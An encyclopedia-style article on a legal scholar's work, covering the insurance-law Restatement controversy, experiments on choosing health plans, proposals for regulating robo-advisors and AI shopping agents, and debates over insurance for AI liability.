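How much harm they do depends on numbers Priest doesn't give. If forfeiture cost insurers an extra $1 million on one policy in a thousand, it would add $1,000 to the average premium. If it did so on one policy in a hundred thousand, it would add $10.

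The American Insurance Association, a trade group, supported Priest's paper with a grant, though he says it did not influence his ideas. The *George Mason Law Review* published the final version, *A Principled Approach Toward Insurance Law* (Priest, 2017), and Baker and Logue replied in the same volume.

The Reporters answered the charge that their rules departed from existing law by saying that all of them had a basis in it and that most already applied in most states. A. Hugh Scott, another critic, quoted them in Law360 as denying that any were "either radical or new". Their answer is good on settlement, where the basic duty was old, but much weaker on the plain-meaning presumption and the 2017 forfeiture rule, both of which they withdrew within a year.

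Priest also accused Baker and Logue of ignoring how insurance markets work. He argued that buyers read the main terms, such as limits and deductibles, and can trust regulators and competition to take care of the rest. Baker and Logue thought he was relying on an outdated model of rational buyers, and that their rules fitted newer research on how people actually buy insurance. They wrote their drafts on the assumption that ordinary people don't read their policies and can't reasonably be expected to.

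On premiums, the Reporters pointed out that Priest had not shown any trouble in the states where courts already followed the same rules. They challenged insurers to give independent researchers the data to test his prediction. The challenge was fair, and Baker had long made it in his own research. But they also had no data showing that forfeiture would make insurers defend more cases.

Both sides thought the rules might raise premiums. In *ALI's Proposed Insurance Law Restatement* (Law360, 2017), a critic who had heard Baker speak at a December 2016 conference wrote that he had described the rules as an incentive for insurers to defend and settle more cases. The critic's first thought was that premiums would go up. The Reporters had already conceded in their 2015 draft that forfeiture might make insurance more expensive, but they thought a more certain defence was worth the extra cost. Priest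 thought buyers should decide for themselves whether it was.

Schwartz and Appel concluded that the final text still favours policyholders with few exceptions, and advised courts to treat it with caution. One exception is the rule for harm that builds up over many years, such as asbestos disease. If the harm developed over twenty years and an insurer covered five of them, that insurer pays only a quarter of the loss, and the policyholder bears the share for any years without cover. Policyholders' lawyers also complained that the test for bad faith was too hard to meet, because a policyholder would have to prove both that the insurer had no reasonable basis for its conduct and that it knew of its obligation or recklessly disregarded it.

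### Legislatures and courts

Opponents who lost in the Institute went to state legislatures, some before the final vote. Tennessee passed a law in early 2018 requiring courts to give policy language its ordinary meaning. The governors of six states, including Texas and Iowa, warned the Institute that legislation might follow. That summer Ohio added a clause to a public works funding bill, declaring that the Restatement "does not constitute the public policy of this state". Michigan passed a similar law later in 2018, and North Dakota and Arkansas did so in 2019, before the Institute published the final text.

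Other states passed resolutions, which are weaker than laws. Kentucky's House urged courts not to rely on the Restatement, and Indiana's legislature declared that it did not reflect Indiana law. Louisiana's Senate objected only to the parts that conflicted with Louisiana law. Even a law like Ohio's probably leaves judges free to reach the same result as the Restatement by relying on their own state's earlier cases.

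A court seems to have first cited the approved text within three months. In *Catlin v. CBL* (2018), a Delaware court held that an insurer could not recover defence costs it had already paid, and noted that this agreed with the Restatement. Under that rule, an insurer that defends a suit and later proves it had no duty to do so can't recover its costs unless the policy or the policyholder's agreement allows it. Priest had criticised the rule because it conflicts with the Institute's own Restatement on restitution, the law of recovering money that someone else has unfairly kept.

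State supreme courts have since split on the question. Nevada's court allowed an insurer to recover its costs in *Nautilus v. Access Medical* (2021), reasoning that the policyholder would otherwise be unjustly enriched. Hawaii's court refused in *St. Paul v. Bodell* (2023), where the policy did not provide for repayment.

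## How did he come to write on robo-advice, insurtech and AI?

Baker and Logue wrote the Restatement on the assumption that ordinary people don't read their insurance policies. During the same years, Baker helped test how well people choose health insurance when a website reduces each policy to a few numbers. Those experiments led him to automated advice and then to AI.

### Choosing a health plan

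The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up new health insurance exchanges. Competition on an exchange lowers prices only if buyers can tell which plan is the better deal. *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?* (Johnson, Hassin and colleagues, 2013) reports six online experiments that tested whether buyers can do this. Baker was one of the five authors. Eric Johnson, who studies decision-making at Columbia, led the work.

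Participants imagined buying health insurance for a family of three. The researchers told them how often the family would see a doctor that year and what its other medical costs would be. Each participant then chose one plan from a set of four and one from a set of eight, trying to find the plan in each set that would cost least over the year.

To find it, they had to add up twelve monthly premiums, the fees for doctor's visits, and the smaller of the deductible and the family's other costs. Suppose a family expects nine visits at $20 each and $900 of other costs. A plan with a $380 premium and an $800 deductible would cost the family $5,540 for the year. A plan with a $450 premium and a $200 deductible looks safer but would cost $5,780.

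In the first experiment, people found the cheapest of four plans 42% of the time. With eight plans, they found it 21% of the time, statistically no better than guessing. Paying them for right answers didn't help. They gave too much weight to deductibles, as a buyer who picked the second plan above would. They were fairly confident, but their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

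Columbia MBA students did much better, choosing correctly 73% of the time, and those who used a spreadsheet reached 85%. So the task was possible, but most people needed help with it.

In the last experiment, everyone had a short lesson first, but people who got no other help still chose plans that cost an average of $533 too much. A calculator showing each plan's yearly cost reduced the errors, and so did a default that preselected the cheapest plan. With both, the average error fell to $77.

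Johnson and colleagues multiplied the $456 difference by 20 million buyers and estimated savings of about $9 billion a year. They warn that this figure depends on the plans they used. It also assumes that a website knows each family's medical costs in advance. The researchers knew those costs because they had invented them, but a real exchange has to predict them.

Some evidence also comes from real purchases. Johnson and colleagues cite a study in which only 12% of older people had picked their most cost-effective Medicare drug plan. According to *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, people in that market were more likely to switch plans after receiving a letter naming the plan that would lower their expected costs.

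Baker then worked with Johnson and Benedict Dellaert, a marketing scholar at Erasmus University Rotterdam, on how a website should sort and group plans for each buyer. A site with forty plans might show the five that seem to fit best and keep the rest a click away. They found that changing the order changed what people chose. Choices also shifted when a large private exchange began ranking plans by quality as well as cost. Baker and Dellaert (2018), in *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, treat these results partly as a warning, because a company can use the same techniques to mislead people.

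### Picwell

Baker co-founded Picwell, which sold the cost predictions that a health insurance exchange needs. It applied machine learning to insurance claims to estimate a customer's costs from those of similar people. Its software powered an exchange where the insurance broker Aon offered health plans to retirees.

Baker therefore had a business interest in the kind of tool he was writing about. Dellaert had a similar interest because he sat on the supervisory board of the largest online insurance broker in the Netherlands. They disclosed both interests in the first footnote of their 2018 essay.

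Baker's interest in Picwell could matter in parts of the essay. For example, the essay suggests that regulators skip checks on the IT systems of small new firms that sell only to businesses with good reason to check for themselves, and Picwell may well have qualified. But most of the essay calls for closer scrutiny of companies like his, which would have required time and money from Picwell.

### Why regulators should look inside a robo-advisor

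Baker and Dellaert defined a robo-advisor as an automated service that ranks financial products for consumers or matches consumers to them. Most people used the term only for investment services, but Baker and Dellaert included insurance and loan websites because they wanted the regulators of all three industries to work together.

Regulators already expect human advisers to be competent and honest, and to recommend suitable products. Baker and Dellaert argue that a well-designed program should do at least as well. A broker advising university staff on health plans can offer only rules of thumb, such as "professors prefer the expensive plan with a wide choice of doctors." That will be bad advice for some professors. A program can estimate each person's costs under every plan. Its designers can also have it rank plans without considering commissions, whereas a broker who earns more from one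 plan will find that hard to ignore.

They admit that the words "well-designed" bias the argument in favour of robo-advisors. The companies that build or buy robo-advisors often earn commissions, and they can choose a ranking that favours the products that pay them best. Or they can keep the ranking fair but use the page layout to steer people towards other products.

The essay divides a robo-advisor into four parts, each requiring different expertise to check. The table combines these parts with questions from Baker and Dellaert's later talk, *Regulatory Challenges for Robo-Advice*.

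| Part | What can go wrong | What a regulator could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or matching algorithm | It favours products that pay the seller more, or rests on a poor model | What is it trying to maximise, and what alternatives did its designers reject? |
| Customer and product data | Insurers withhold data, or the records are wrong or incomplete | Where does the data come from, and what does the firm do about gaps? |
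| Choice architecture | The layout leads people away from the best-ranked products | How did the firm test it, and how do purchases differ from recommendations? |
| IT infrastructure | The system is insecure or unreliable | Is it secure, private and stable? |

The last question about choice architecture is useful when a human agent closes the sale. A website might recommend one plan, and a call-centre agent might then talk the customer into another that pays a higher commission. Testing the website alone would miss this. Baker and Dellaert suggest that regulators make firms record both the recommendation and the purchase, and explain any pattern in the differences.

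Scale creates a further risk. Suppose 1,000 brokers each advise 200 people, and each broker has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a new type of policy and misadvising all their clients. About 20 brokers will get it wrong, harming about 4,000 people. If a single program with the same 2% chance of error advises all 200,000 people, the average harm is the same, but there is a 98% chance that it harms nobody and a 2% chance that it harms everyone.

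Advice on this scale can also change the market. If a popular program sends healthy customers to one health plan, the customers left in other plans will be sicker on average, and their premiums may rise, even if each recommendation is right for the person who gets it.

But a single program is also cheaper to check. An examiner who spends $500,000 testing the program in this example spends $2.50 per customer. The same budget spread over 1,000 brokers would be $500 each, too little for much of an examination. This is a good argument, though the saving shrinks if the firm keeps changing its program and each version needs a new test. Regulators would also have to hire people who understand data science and psychology.

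Baker and Dellaert wanted regulators to start by studying the market and building expertise, then write stricter rules as robo-advisors grew. They saw no evidence of much harm yet. In early 2017 the largest investment robo-advisor managed about $60 billion, in an American retirement market of roughly $25 trillion. They also opposed holding robo-advisors to a higher standard than human advisors for the time being.

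They worried that close supervision could backfire if every firm copied the design that regulators seemed to like, since one flaw could then affect the whole market. They proposed cash prizes for organisations that devise contests between robo-advisors, so that firms would compete on several measures of quality. The contests would change over time, which they thought would make firms less likely to all tune their products to the same measure.

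### Records and secret tests

In *Behavioral Finance, Decumulation, and the Regulatory Strategy for Robo-Advice* (2019), Baker and Dellaert applied the argument to decumulation, the spending down of savings in retirement. They surveyed eight investment services and found that none offered a full set of automated tools for it. The services aimed directly at consumers had no automated tool for choosing a Medicare plan or deciding whether to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Baker and Dellaert pointed to better Medicare tools, including Aon's, so Baker's business interest was relevant here too.

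The way advisers are paid may discourage good advice about annuities. An adviser who charges 0.5% a year on a $500,000 portfolio earns $2,500. If the client spends $200,000 of it on an annuity, the fee falls to $1,500. Commissions create the opposite problem, because they reward an adviser for selling an annuity whether or not it is a good one.

Baker and Dellaert made two proposals. The first, which they had already raised in 2018, would require firms to record exactly how their program reached each recommendation, like an aircraft's "black box". Firms often update their algorithms and data, so without a record it may be impossible to work out years later why a retiree got bad advice. Few firms would keep one voluntarily, because customers could use it against them in court, so Baker and Dellaert wanted the requirement to apply to all firms.

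Second, they proposed that regulators draw up a simple list of dos and don'ts and test programs against it. Examiners would enter the details of invented customers, keep these scenarios secret, and change them over time. For example, an examiner could enter the same retiree twice and change only the commission each annuity pays. If the recommendation changed, the program would be taking commissions into account.

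They thought regulators already had enough legal power to examine automated investment advice. By 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had made such advice one of its inspection priorities.

### Chatbots and voice assistants

In the talk, Baker and Dellaert also discussed insurtech. One of their examples was Lemonade, an online insurer with a chatbot called Maya that sells policies and another called Jim that handles claims. They distinguished such chatbots from tools that match a consumer to a product, like the comparison site Policygenius. The difference matters to a buyer because an insurer has little reason to have its own chatbot mention a rival's cheaper policy. Baker and Dellaert asked whether governments should license robo-advice software, much as they license human agents.

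In 2020 Baker, Dellaert and other researchers considered what would happen when people shopped by talking to assistants such as Alexa. Because a listener can keep only a few plans in mind, while a screen can show eight at once, they expected people to consider fewer options and to be easier for sellers to influence. They left these predictions for others to test.

They thought contract law would give consumers little protection, because a company can disclose a bias in long contract terms that almost nobody reads. They saw promise in one approach, making the assistant a fiduciary with a legal duty to put the consumer's interests first. That duty would forbid it to rank an insurance policy higher because the insurer had paid the assistant's maker, and auditors could check the assistant's records for compliance.

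### Regulators and newer AI

State insurance regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which set up a task force on innovation and technology in 2017 (NAIC, 2023). An NAIC research brief written to support the task force summarised the regulatory ideas in a 2017 article. The article may have been Baker and Dellaert (2017), the working paper that became their essay, but this is unconfirmed.

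In December 2023 the NAIC's members adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, as reported in CollisionWeek's *NAIC Members Approve Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers* (2023). Each state can choose whether to issue the bulletin as guidance. It is addressed to insurers, but Baker and Dellaert had also wanted regulators to examine the brokers and comparison sites that rank insurers' products. In *Switching Sides*, Hilton (2025) reported advocates' complaint that the NAIC's effort on AI was "devoid of any guidance".

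The robo-advisors of 2018 were also much simpler than today's AI agents. Baker and Dellaert largely left machine learning out of their analysis because they believed few robo-advisors used it, though Picwell did use it to predict costs. Most programs followed rules that their designers could explain. An agent built on a large language model can search for products, discuss them and buy one if the user allows it. It may answer the same question differently each time, and its developers often can't tell why it gave a particular answer.

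A black-box record would still show what such an agent read, recommended and bought, but might not explain the choice. Secret tests would need many more runs, because an examiner who runs a scenario once will almost certainly miss a problem such as an agent recommending an unsuitable policy once in 200 tries. A 95% chance of seeing that problem would take about 600 runs. Baker and Dellaert's worry about scale seems more pressing now, because many companies build their agents on the same few models.

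### Insuring liability for AI

Robo-advice raised the question of how to supervise AI that helps people buy insurance. Baker has since joined a discussion about insurance that pays when AI harms someone. At the Connecticut conference on 30 May 2025, he was on the second of two panels about how insurance can and should influence AI and the law that governs it. The revised agenda, UConn Insurance Law Center's *AI, Insurance Law, and Regulation* (2025), lists the other speakers as Josephine Wolff, Philip Dawson of Armilla, and the law professor Gabriel Weil.

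The questions set for the two panels included whether governments should require AI firms to carry liability insurance, and whether the law should protect firms whose AI systems are at least as safe as human operators. Such protection could make a firm's risk easier for an insurer to judge, because the insurer could compare the firm's accident rate with that of human operators.

Baker said on the day that it was "exciting to hear how insurance entrepreneurs are tooling up" for AI, according to the conference report in UConn Insurance Law Center's *A Festschrift in honor of Professor Kenneth S. Abraham* (2026). The remark is friendly to the new businesses but gives little idea of whether he expects them to make AI safer. He does not appear to have published a paper on AI liability.

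Others have applied his older work to AI. *LawAI Research Notes I*, a set of notes on a personal website, cites his book with Griffith on D&O insurance while discussing how cover might affect AI firms. The notes suggest that insured firms might spend too much on settlements and publicity campaigns after an accident. Wolff and Schwarcz doubt that insurance will do much to make AI safer, while Trout is more hopeful. Baker has studied the same question in older markets.

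In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are optimistic that businesses will be able to buy cover for harm from AI. They point out that many existing policies already provide it without mentioning AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. If a warehouse robot injures a visitor, an ordinary liability policy may pay because it covers bodily injury. They expect insurance written specifically for AI to grow like cyber insurance, which went from very little to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

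However, insurers can remove silent cover. According to Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap*, a law firm's guide to technology contracts, the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 general liability policies. A business whose insurer adds one may have to buy separate cover. Henson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* for specialised insurance to fill such gaps, and thinks growing litigation makes demand for it inevitable.

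The think tank CSIS is more worried. Its *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the main problem is that insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether the customer's safety controls exist. They therefore can't price moral hazard, or tell whether the riskiest firms are the ones buying cover. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and cyber insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. Abraham and Sharkey could be right that AI cover will become widely available even if CSIS is right that insurers will struggle to make customers safer.

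How much cover businesses need will also depend on how courts assign liability. Anat Lior, a law professor who also spoke at the conference, thinks existing tort law can adapt to AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a part in the arguments. The judges mostly relied on existing legal doctrines. That should help insurers, who have long experience of claims under those doctrines, although few of those claims involved AI.
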